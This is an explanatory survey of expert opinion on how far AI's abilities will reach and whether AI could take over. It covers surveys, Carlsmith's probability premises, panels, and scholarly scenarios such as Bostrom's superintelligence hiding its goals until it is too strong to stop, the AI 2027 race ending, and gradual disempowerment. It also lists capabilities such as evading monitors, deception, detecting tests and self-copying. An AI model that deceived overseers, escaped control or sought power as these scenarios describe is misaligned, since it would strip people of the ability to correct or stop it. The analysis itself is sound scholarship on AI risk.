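# Expert opinion on how far AI's abilities will reach and whether AI will take over

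## Two questions about AI's reach and human control

Expert opinion on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the judgements of AI researchers, economists, forecasters and other specialists about what AI will be able to do and how it will affect the world. Since 1972, researchers have collected these judgements through questionnaires, interviews, panels and forecasting tournaments.

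Most of what experts have been asked about AI's future comes down to two questions. The first is how far AI will reach, meaning how large its effect on society will be and how many tasks and areas of life it will cover. The second is whether people will stay in control or AI systems could come to run human affairs against human wishes. An expert can answer "further than electricity" to the first and "people will very probably stay in control" to the second without contradiction.

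### How large and how wide

AI's reach has two parts, size and scope. Size is how much AI changes society, compared with, say, electricity or agriculture. Scope is the range of tasks or areas of life that AI's abilities and effects cover. It helps to separate the two because a technology can have a large effect in only a few areas. Nuclear weapons, for example, enormously changed war between great powers but hardly changed how people cook, study or keep accounts.

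Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, built a scale from these two dimensions, which they called "extremity" and "breadth". Earlier writers had compared "transformative AI" to the industrial revolution without settling what would count as comparable. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's minimum condition is that a transformative technology brings practically irreversible change, which even a motivated group with the knowledge and resources could not undo. Electricity easily meets this condition, because switching it off now would disrupt healthcare and trade so badly that a great many people would die.

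Above that minimum, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone set three levels. Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. They thought surveillance systems and drone swarms could do this to policing and armed conflict without any further technical advance. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and its sign is a rise in productivity across the whole economy. Radically transformative AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution and change the long-run trends in human progress, such as those in economic output and physical health. They found no clear case of one invention doing that alone, but they think AI might, because it is more a method that produces a cluster of inventions than a single invention.

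One weakness of the scale is that it treats breadth and extremity as rising together, which its makers admit is a convenience. A surveillance system that kept a dictatorship in power for centuries would start on the lowest level but have consequences nearer the highest. Still, the historical parallels help people specify what they mean by "big", and later researchers have kept the idea, including the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in their Technological Richter Scale.

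According to the paper, radical transformation does not require a machine with a human-like mind. Many separate AI services, each limited, could together do most of the work that people now do for pay. AI as a whole would then have very wide scope, though no single system would. This matters a good deal for control, because the question of who is in charge is different for a thousand limited services than for one general agent.

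### Why great reach need not mean takeover

The reach of AI's abilities matters for human control because a takeover would require particular abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence for policymakers, sets out three conditions for a severe loss of control. AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy them in settings where the systems have, or can gain, the access to do so. The relevant capabilities include long-range planning, deception, persuasion, evading monitors, telling a test from real use, and copying oneself to new hardware. A program that reads X-rays superbly has none of these, and if AI stays narrow in that way, most takeover scenarios would not begin.

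However, narrow AI is not necessarily safe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) points out that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. A model good only at designing pathogens would be enough if people who wanted to use a pathogen had access to it, though people would still be making the decisions in that case.

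Very broad abilities would give an AI the means to take control, but whether it did would also depend on its tendencies and on how people deployed it. A system that could do every job in the economy might run only in short, monitored sessions with no access to its own code, or it might have no tendency to resist its owners. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The studies covered eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for loss of control. Several of these are tendencies more than skills, such as self-preservation and reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. The researchers rated the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the experiments, most of which took place in artificial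 settings, and is not a probability. The models tested also date from mid-2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from the rating about how systems a generation later behave.

There is, however, a serious argument that the further AI's abilities reach, the more likely humans are to lose control of it. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these things help with almost any goal. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is the best-known detailed version. If the thesis holds for real systems, those able to take over will also tend to seek power. Greater ability may also lead to riskier deployment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, expect economic and strategic pressure to push more capable systems into higher-stakes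 work with broader permissions. Someone who accepts both steps will think a takeover much more likely in a world of very capable AI than someone who expects developers to shape and check their systems' goals.

That disagreement exists even among people who expect the same technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the brightest people in every domain, and expects its first owner to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The "extinction" camp largely agrees about the pace and extent of progress but thinks nobody will know how to control the result. These two camps therefore foresee equally great upheaval but disagree about whether a human will be in control afterward. The "replacement" camp expects AI to do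 some or nearly all human work while people remain owners and consumers.

### Takeover and its neighbours

People use several words for the bad outcomes of AI almost interchangeably in public debate. The words overlap in meaning, but each covers cases that another does not. The examples below are invented.

| Outcome | Meaning | A case that counts | What the case is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People become unable to direct, correct or stop AI systems | An AI agent copies itself between data centres faster than engineers can delete it | Not a takeover: governments still govern |
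| Takeover | AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes | AI systems seize every government and army, then feed and house everyone | Not extinction: everyone lives |
| Severe disempowerment | The human species permanently loses its power over its future | Over decades people willingly hand every decision to AI, and can no longer take any back | Not a takeover: the handover was voluntary |
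| Extinction | No human beings remain | A cult uses an AI model to design a pathogen that kills everybody | Not a takeover: the AI never held power |
| Mass-death catastrophe | A large share of humanity dies, for example more than 10% | States fight a war with AI-designed weapons and a billion people die | Not extinction: the survivors rule themselves |

"Takeover" has stricter definitions than the one in the table. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines it as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. Misaligned here means that the AIs act egregiously against their developers' intentions and answer to no other human group. Power that AIs acquire by trading with people, in deals they largely honour, does not count. An economy in which AI systems fairly bought up everything would therefore not be a takeover, even if people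 had almost no say left.

The same post gives reasons for treating takeover and extinction as separate events. AIs might kill people because it helped them win, or as a by-product of industrial expansion on a scale that could boil the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such AIs could eventually reach, so even a faint motive to spare humanity might be enough. The post puts the chance of literal extinction at 25% if misaligned AIs take over, a guess its author calls speculative. One reader disagreed about the motive, which nobody can yet measure, and put the chance of AIs caring even slightly at no more than 10 to 15%.

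"Loss of control" is an even looser term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it only for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. As Stix and colleagues read it, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A US Senate bill is broader still and includes any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which would cover many ordinary software faults. In response, Stix and colleagues divided the term into three degrees according to how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop: deviation (some harm, easy to contain), bounded loss of control (great harm, hard but possible to contain) and strict loss of control (maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction).

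Writers also differ over whether loss of control requires the AI to do anything. Loss of control is called active when AI systems work against oversight, and passive when people gradually give up decisions, through trust or competitive pressure, until they can no longer follow what the machines are doing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both, while Uuk and colleagues assess only the active kind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies the idea most broadly, including a case in which AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts and people lose control of an institution without any AI gaining it.

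### What most surveys measure

Despite these distinctions, few researchers ask experts about takeover by name. Most ask about extinction or numbers of deaths.

The most common wording comes from a large survey of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answer is one number for two outcomes, and no one can separate them afterwards. The question also doesn't specify a cause, so a cult's use of a pathogen counts as much as a machine coup. Another version narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". That is closer to takeover, but a takeover that people later reversed would still not count. The organisers of a Harvard event, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before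 and After a Public Event* (2026), adapted the general wording for their audience and added "unimpeded" in parentheses.

Forecasting projects tend to measure AI risk by deaths. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets its threshold at a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, with a separate question for one that AI directly causes. A judge can settle such a forecast by counting deaths, whereas there is no agreed test for when AI systems have taken over. But a forecast of deaths leaves out a bloodless takeover and includes an AI-assisted war, so the figure is not the probability of takeover, or even an upper limit on it.

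### Whose opinions

"Expert" covers people with quite different kinds of knowledge. AI researchers build and study the systems, so they know what current methods can do and where they fail. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they surveyed have no known skill at forecasting, and that specialists in many fields have forecast poorly. Safety specialists study how AI systems could go wrong and how to prevent it. They have usually thought longest about takeover, but people who find the danger far-fetched are unlikely to choose the job, so the group is skewed toward people who take it seriously. Economists know how earlier technologies spread and affected wages and growth, which is much more relevant to questions of size and scope than to whether a machine might deceive its operators.

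Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts and no special knowledge of AI. The group grew out of the Good Judgment project, part of a US intelligence programme. The project's organisers taught volunteers about errors such as confirmation bias, put them in teams and tracked every forecast. Some volunteers consistently beat even professional intelligence analysts, a discovery that Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* describes as unplanned. The label "superforecaster" went to the top 2%, according to the essay *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. Superforecasters' record is limited to short time horizons, as the organisers of a 2022 tournament note in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, so they, like everyone else, have no record on questions about the year 2100.

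Some projects deliberately mix these groups. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts the same questions to AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters so that readers can compare their answers (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

### Medians, means and conditional forecasts

Researchers usually summarize a group's answers with one figure, and the choice of figure can matter as much as the answers. The median is the middle answer when all are in order from lowest to highest, and the mean is the ordinary average. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median is 5% and the mean is 20%. Without the fifth expert, the mean would be 4.5%. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe often follow this pattern of many low answers and a few very high ones,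 so a mean well above the median usually reflects a worried minority rather than widespread worry.

A conditional forecast is a probability on the assumption that something else happens first. Grace and colleagues, for example, told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then asked how good or bad its long-run effects would be. Answers to that question carry no information about whether HLMI will arrive. To get an overall probability one has to multiply. For a person who thinks a takeover impossible without HLMI,

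P(takeover) = P(HLMI) × P(takeover, given HLMI).

If an expert sees a 60% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive this century, and a 10% chance of an AI takeover this century if it does, her overall estimate of the takeover risk is 6%. A colleague who is certain that HLMI will arrive this century, but puts the risk of takeover at 6%, has the same overall estimate. In a survey with a question only about the overall risk, the two would appear to agree, although they disagree about both AI's reach and human control.

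People also tend to drop the condition when they repeat a number. The 25% chance of extinction in the Redwood Research post assumes that a takeover has happened. For a reader who thinks a takeover is 10% likely, that means a 2.5% chance of extinction through takeover.

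## Takeover scenarios in fiction and scholarship, and how experts rate them

An expert's probability of AI takeover means little without knowing what kind of takeover the expert had in mind. Some scenarios require an AI that surpasses people at everything. Others can start from a single ability, and in at least one of those, no AI needs to seek power.

### Robot revolts in fiction

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and the standard plot, in which people build synthetic servants that grow more capable, rebel, and slaughter most of humanity. The robots are so angry and short-sighted that they lose the secret of making more robots. Such a revolt requires machines with wide enough abilities to do human work and then beat human armies, and the machines must also resent their position.

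In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware, decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. Starting the war requires only control of the missiles, which people have already given it, but hunting down the survivors requires factories and robots that run without human help. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines won their war long ago and farm people for energy while a simulation keeps their minds busy. This scenario would require an entire machine civilisation.

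Scholars who worry about takeover often find these films unhelpful. Stephen Hawking thought the danger was competence rather than malice, and compared such an AI to someone who floods an anthill while building a hydroelectric dam. An AI that did want everyone dead would have little reason to send humanoid robots when a pathogen would be quicker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom blames a "good story bias" toward scenarios that make a good plot, which usually needs a fight that people could win. Sceptics see less difference between the films and the scholarship, and a 2009 panel of AI researchers was wary of both science-fiction writers and futurists.

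Some older fiction, in which the machines act without hatred, is closer to what scholars now describe. In *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to guard people from harm stop them from doing anything risky and drug them into contentment. In *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer takes control of the world to prevent war, the job its makers gave it.

### One machine that outgrows everyone

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism central to most scholarly takeover scenarios. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Although Good's machine excels at everything, the loop needs only skill at AI research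 to start. In interviews, AI researchers disagree about how likely such a loop is.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how this mechanism could lead to a takeover in stages. People build an AI that is good enough at AI research to take over its own improvement. It becomes superintelligent, realises that its makers would switch it off if they knew its goals, and behaves well while it prepares in secret. Once it is too strong to stop, it acts openly. By then it has to be far better than humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking and engineering. Its final goal could be almost anything, because in Bostrom's view nearly any goal can in principle be combined with any level of intelligence.

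Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the bleakest version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because engineers train a modern AI by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until its outputs look right, rather than by writing its goals, they can end up with a system whose drives nobody chose. If such a system becomes superintelligent, they argue, it will want a world that has no place for people and will be able to bring it about. In the book's illustrative story, an AI escapes from its company, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the story as a forecast. They compare the situation to playing a strong chess program, where one can't predict the moves but can predict who will win. The comparison assumes that the better thinker is nearly certain to win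 in the real world, as in chess, and their critics dispute much of the argument on this point.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives dates for a similar sequence of events. During 2027 a fictional American company automates its own research, with each generation of AI building the next. AI first becomes superhuman at programming and research, and its wider abilities follow from those. One generation acquires goals of its own and designs a successor that shares them. The company finds evidence of this and must choose whether to slow down. If it does not, the AIs become so useful that governments entrust them with the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 the AIs kill everyone with biological weapons. If it does, only a few people keep control. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo,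 describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to AI takeover that doesn't require any AI to deceive people or plan a coup. Their premise is that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. A government that relies on its citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers has reasons to keep them healthy and reasonably content.

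Suppose AI then becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that do not. Wages shrink, and people have less power as consumers and strikers. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to voters. People could try to protect their economic position through politics, but the companies that gain from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politics too.

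Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of decline. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but most of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people can no longer afford necessities. The scenario requires AI with a very wide range of abilities, competitive with people even in art and companionship, but no single system has to be a brilliant strategist. It might not count as a takeover, since people may willingly approve each step.

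The mechanism has never fully played out, so the evidence for it is indirect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The scenarios also assume that people who still have votes, property and police would fail to use them in time. Kulveit and colleagues explain why that could happen but do not show that it is likely.

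The scenarios also differ from one another on motive, speed and fighting.

| Scenario | Motive | Speed | Is there a fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot revolt in fiction | Resentment, or fear of humans | Sudden uprising, often a long war | Yes, and people often win |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | An unintended goal, for which power is useful | Possibly days once self-improvement takes off | Barely; people learn of the plan too late |
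| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Strange drives left over from training | Fast, with no fixed timetable | Hardly; the AI is far too capable |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Goals acquired in training | About three years | No; one attack after years of trust |
| Gradual disempowerment | None needed; competition is enough | Gradual, with no fixed timetable | No; people lose their leverage first |

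The common objection that a machine would have no reason to hate us applies to the films but not to any of the scholarly scenarios. Better objections are that AI might not develop harmful goals, or that even capable systems might not be able to gain power in pursuit of them.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raised such objections in April 2025 in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think it could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. But they expect this to take decades, with people remaining in control throughout.

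Their argument about speed separates invention, innovation and diffusion, which run on different timescales. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The large language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps, and continues as people and organisations adapt to what the products make possible. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that adopts it must test it, retrain staff, settle who is liable for errors and satisfy regulators. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to rebuild their factories around the new source of power. The newsletter *Existential and/or Normal Technology* traces this emphasis on diffusion to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studies how the spread of technologies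 affects the power of states.

Poor reliability slows diffusion further. An agent that completes a task nine times out of ten may score well on a benchmark and still be useless for paying invoices. Narayanan, Kapoor and their coauthors propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026).

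Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. Even an AI that is extremely good at reasoning has power over a bank or an army only if someone connects it to one. Its owners can limit its permissions, monitor and audit it, and install ways to shut it down, much as they already do with dangerous machinery and untrustworthy employees. As AI does more of the work, supervising it becomes a larger share of what people do. They also doubt the story of an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips, because a system that interpreted its instructions so badly would fail at small tasks first, and nobody would then trust it with large ones. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. For the risks that remain, they recommend making society resilient to accidents and misuse.

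*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the reply from Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, argues that AI will start improving itself in two to ten years and that the resulting systems will make current limits irrelevant. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the inference itself, arguing that a technology may be unlike earlier ones even if its effects arrive gradually at first. Deception is a particular difficulty for the paperclip reply, because a system that would be exposed by failing at small tasks can escape notice by doing them well to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that testing and monitoring can manage.

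Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulators to penalize companies that lose control of their AI. Kulveit and colleagues also challenge this view, because they expect companies that spend too much on keeping control to lose out to competitors. Both could be right in different industries. An airline whose planes crash loses customers, but an investment fund that lets AI trade unsupervised may do well for years.

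### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

The agreement depends on "strong AGI", by which they mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply, including learning new tasks and operating autonomously. Both groups think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that the result would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it that soon, because they think strong AGI can come only from long experience in the real world, not from a laboratory. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves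 recursive self-improvement. At the time, Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, all later than their medians in April.

They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that today's AIs should not control critical systems autonomously, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards can provide much of the protection that alignment does not. *AI 2027* argues that those safeguards will fail against AI far more capable than people, which would make the unsolved alignment problem much more alarming.

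Both groups expected that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions within a couple of months, and proof-checking software confirmed them. In mathematics, at least, the two groups were too cautious. These results are evidence about AI's capability but provide little evidence about its diffusion, since a proof, unlike a medical use of AI, doesn't need a hospital's approval.

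Kokotajlo's team has since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it would prefer. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China verify a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040.

### Carlsmith's six premises

None of these stories comes with a probability that others can check step by step. Carlsmith (2021) tried to provide one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk, broke the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

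The first premise is that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them. Carlsmith gave this premise a 65% chance of being true. He put the chance of strong incentives to build such systems at 80%, acknowledging that collections of specialised tools might do the work instead.

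The third premise, on alignment, is that it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave it 40%, partly because training may turn out to remove most such tendencies. Next, he thought it 65% likely that deployed systems would seek power in ways that caused more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He gave a 40% chance that this would escalate until nearly all of humanity was permanently disempowered, since people might still contain the problem. Finally, he thought it 95% likely that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.

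Multiplying gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. The first five premises alone describe something very close to a takeover, and their product is 5.4%. The sixth is mostly a judgement about value.

Carlsmith called the figure unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and low and high probabilities for the premises gave overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for each premise.

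### How others rated the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assess the report, and 12 of them gave overall estimates. The company Good Judgment later had superforecasters rate the same premises. They first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

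| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Range among reviewers | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder than misalignment | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% |
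| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Under 0.1% to 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | About 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The ranges for premises 2 to 6 leave out Soares, who merged several premises into one. The reviewer who gave the lowest answer on premise 6 may have misread the premise, and the next lowest answer is 50%.

The reviewers had all read the same document, but they disagreed widely about the overall risk. David Thorstad, a philosopher, put it at about one in five million, while Soares put it above 77%. The median of the 12 estimates is just under 3%, but high estimates from Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the mean to about 17%. The foundation didn't choose the reviewers at random from any profession, so neither figure represents experts in general.

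Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because he gave the alignment premise 0.1% and permanent disempowerment 0.5%. He later explained part of his reasoning in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), where he argues that Carlsmith's kind of argument depends on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis. In this version, an AI would actually pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, rather than power merely being useful to it. Thorstad finds that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes this stronger claim.

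Other low estimates depended heavily on timing. The philosopher David Wallace gave the first premise a 10% chance and put the overall probability at 2%. If such systems were certain to be feasible by 2070 and his other estimates stayed the same, his total would rise to about 17%. The same change would raise Carlsmith's 2021 total only from 5% to 8%. Recent progress in AI is therefore a reason to revise some of these totals much more than others, even if views on alignment haven't changed.

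The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the rest. Multiplying their medians for the first four gives about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking AI, close to the 13.5% that Carlsmith's figures give. They differ widely on the fifth premise, that this damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith gave it 40% and the superforecasters gave it 5%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether people could recover from a disaster, and very little is about how capable AI will become.

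Carlsmith lowered his confidence only somewhat in response. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much superforecasters' record on short-term questions should count in a forecast about 2070. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it, which is a reason to doubt his own estimate too.

### How safety researchers divided the risk

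Carlsmith examined one route to catastrophe, while Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, compared the likelihood of several. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a category for any others.

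Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI. One is Bostrom's single superintelligence, and the other two come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the first of Christiano's scenarios, many AIs accidentally learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically. In the second, an earlier version of gradual disempowerment, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people really want, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The remaining two scenarios are deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI makes worse.

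None of the five scenarios was the favourite, with medians all between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other scenarios" was 20%. (Medians need not add up to 100%.) But individual respondents held strong and conflicting opinions. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents were also not very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty).

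The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined probability of 50%, assuming that a catastrophe occurs. So even people who worked on AI risk attributed only about half of the danger to takeover by misaligned AI. Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field.

The survey's definitions were loose. Readers pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that "due to AI" covered any catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have prevented. That technically includes a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI, built in time, would have stopped. Clarke and his colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios also overlapped. The results reflect opinion in one small field in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

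### What multiplying does to an estimate

Carlsmith's method makes it easy to see where people disagree. Critics, including Soares and Kokotajlo, worry that it also makes the overall probability too low, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy.

It can arise because people avoid extreme answers. Suppose each of six premises deserves 95%, which makes the conclusion 74% likely. A cautious person who gives each premise 80% gets 26%. One reader's comment on the *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* took this to an extreme. Anyone can add premises, such as that the universe won't have ended by then, and ten of them at 99% each will lower the total by nearly a tenth.

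The error can also arise when people fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, then the world has ignored warnings and its safeguards have failed. The chance that the world will also fail at the next step is therefore higher than it seems today, and people who estimate it from today's point of view will multiply by a number that is too low.

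The ratings themselves show signs of the effect. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall. However, several other reviewers' totals match their products almost exactly, and where the two differ, the higher number is not necessarily better. A product of medians can differ from the median of people's own products, and a direct estimate has its own bias, since a vivid story can seem more probable than its separate steps allow. Carlsmith noted in his report that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is only weak reassurance, because he had deliberately kept his answers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps.

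A separate problem, which better answers to the six premises would not fix, is that their product gives the probability of only one path. Carlsmith described it as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He added only a percentage point or two for such cases and left out catastrophes that do not involve power-seeking. The 5% therefore excludes gradual disempowerment, which needs no AI that seeks power. Someone who gave gradual disempowerment an independent 5% chance would put the chance of at least one of the two at 9.75%.

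Lifland and Soares go further and object to listing the conditions for disaster rather than the conditions for safety. Carlsmith asked what must go wrong for humanity to lose control, which makes safety the default. One can just as well list what must go right: developers must solve alignment, every important actor must use the solution, and it must keep working as AI improves. If each of these three conditions is given an 80% chance, the chance of a good outcome is 51%, so a similar reluctance to give extreme answers now leads to an alarming estimate. The choice of list depends on what one expects to happen if nobody does anything special, and Narayanan and Kapoor start from a different answer to that question than Yudkowsky and Soares.

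## Panels that write a joint judgement

Carlsmith's reviewers didn't have to agree with one another, so Soares could give 77% while Thorstad gave one in five million. A deliberating panel has the harder task of arguing until it has a text that all or most of its members can accept. It then publishes that text, usually without a record of what each member thought.

### How a panel settles on its words

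A scientific society, government or international body sets up the panel and names a chair, and either the sponsor or the chair picks the members. Small groups each draft one part of the text, and the other members comment on it. In bigger projects, outside reviewers comment too. The drafters rewrite whatever people object to, and the quickest way to satisfy an objector is often to make the claim vaguer.

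Panels seldom give probabilities, largely because their members can agree on a sentence more easily than on a number. Suppose three members put the chance of an AI takeover this century at 0.1%, 5% and 40%. Any single figure would misrepresent at least two of them. But all three could sign "takeover is unlikely", because each thinks it less likely than not, or "the likelihood is uncertain and the consequences would be severe". To give a probability, they would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover and by what date, which these sentences leave open.

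### Ten men on Lake Como

In June 1972, ten men met at Villa Serbelloni in Italy to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. The organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, invited mostly fellow researchers from universities and industry, plus a banker as "lay assessor". The villa's director thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

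One participant, Cordell Green, wrote an unpublished outline of the discussion. It lists specific risks, including loss of control because people cannot understand complex systems, AI as an aid to "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. The group signed a much milder conclusion. They acknowledged increasingly important social consequences but held that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and they didn't call for any action.

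Powell attributes this caution partly to money. Michie knew that a government-backed review by the mathematician James Lighthill would soon direct funds away from research like his. Others were optimistic. John McCarthy, who had organised the workshop that gave AI its name, expected AI to help people choose better policies.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on AI's long-term future. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, nearly all of them computer scientists, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Their assignment included responding to fears that people could lose control of intelligent machines.

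The members divided into three subgroups. David McAllester's group considered the pace of progress and the fears about control. Milind Tambe's group looked at shorter-term problems, such as privacy and the prospect of criminals using AI to write better malware. David Waltz's group examined ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake. After several months of emails and phone calls, the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California.

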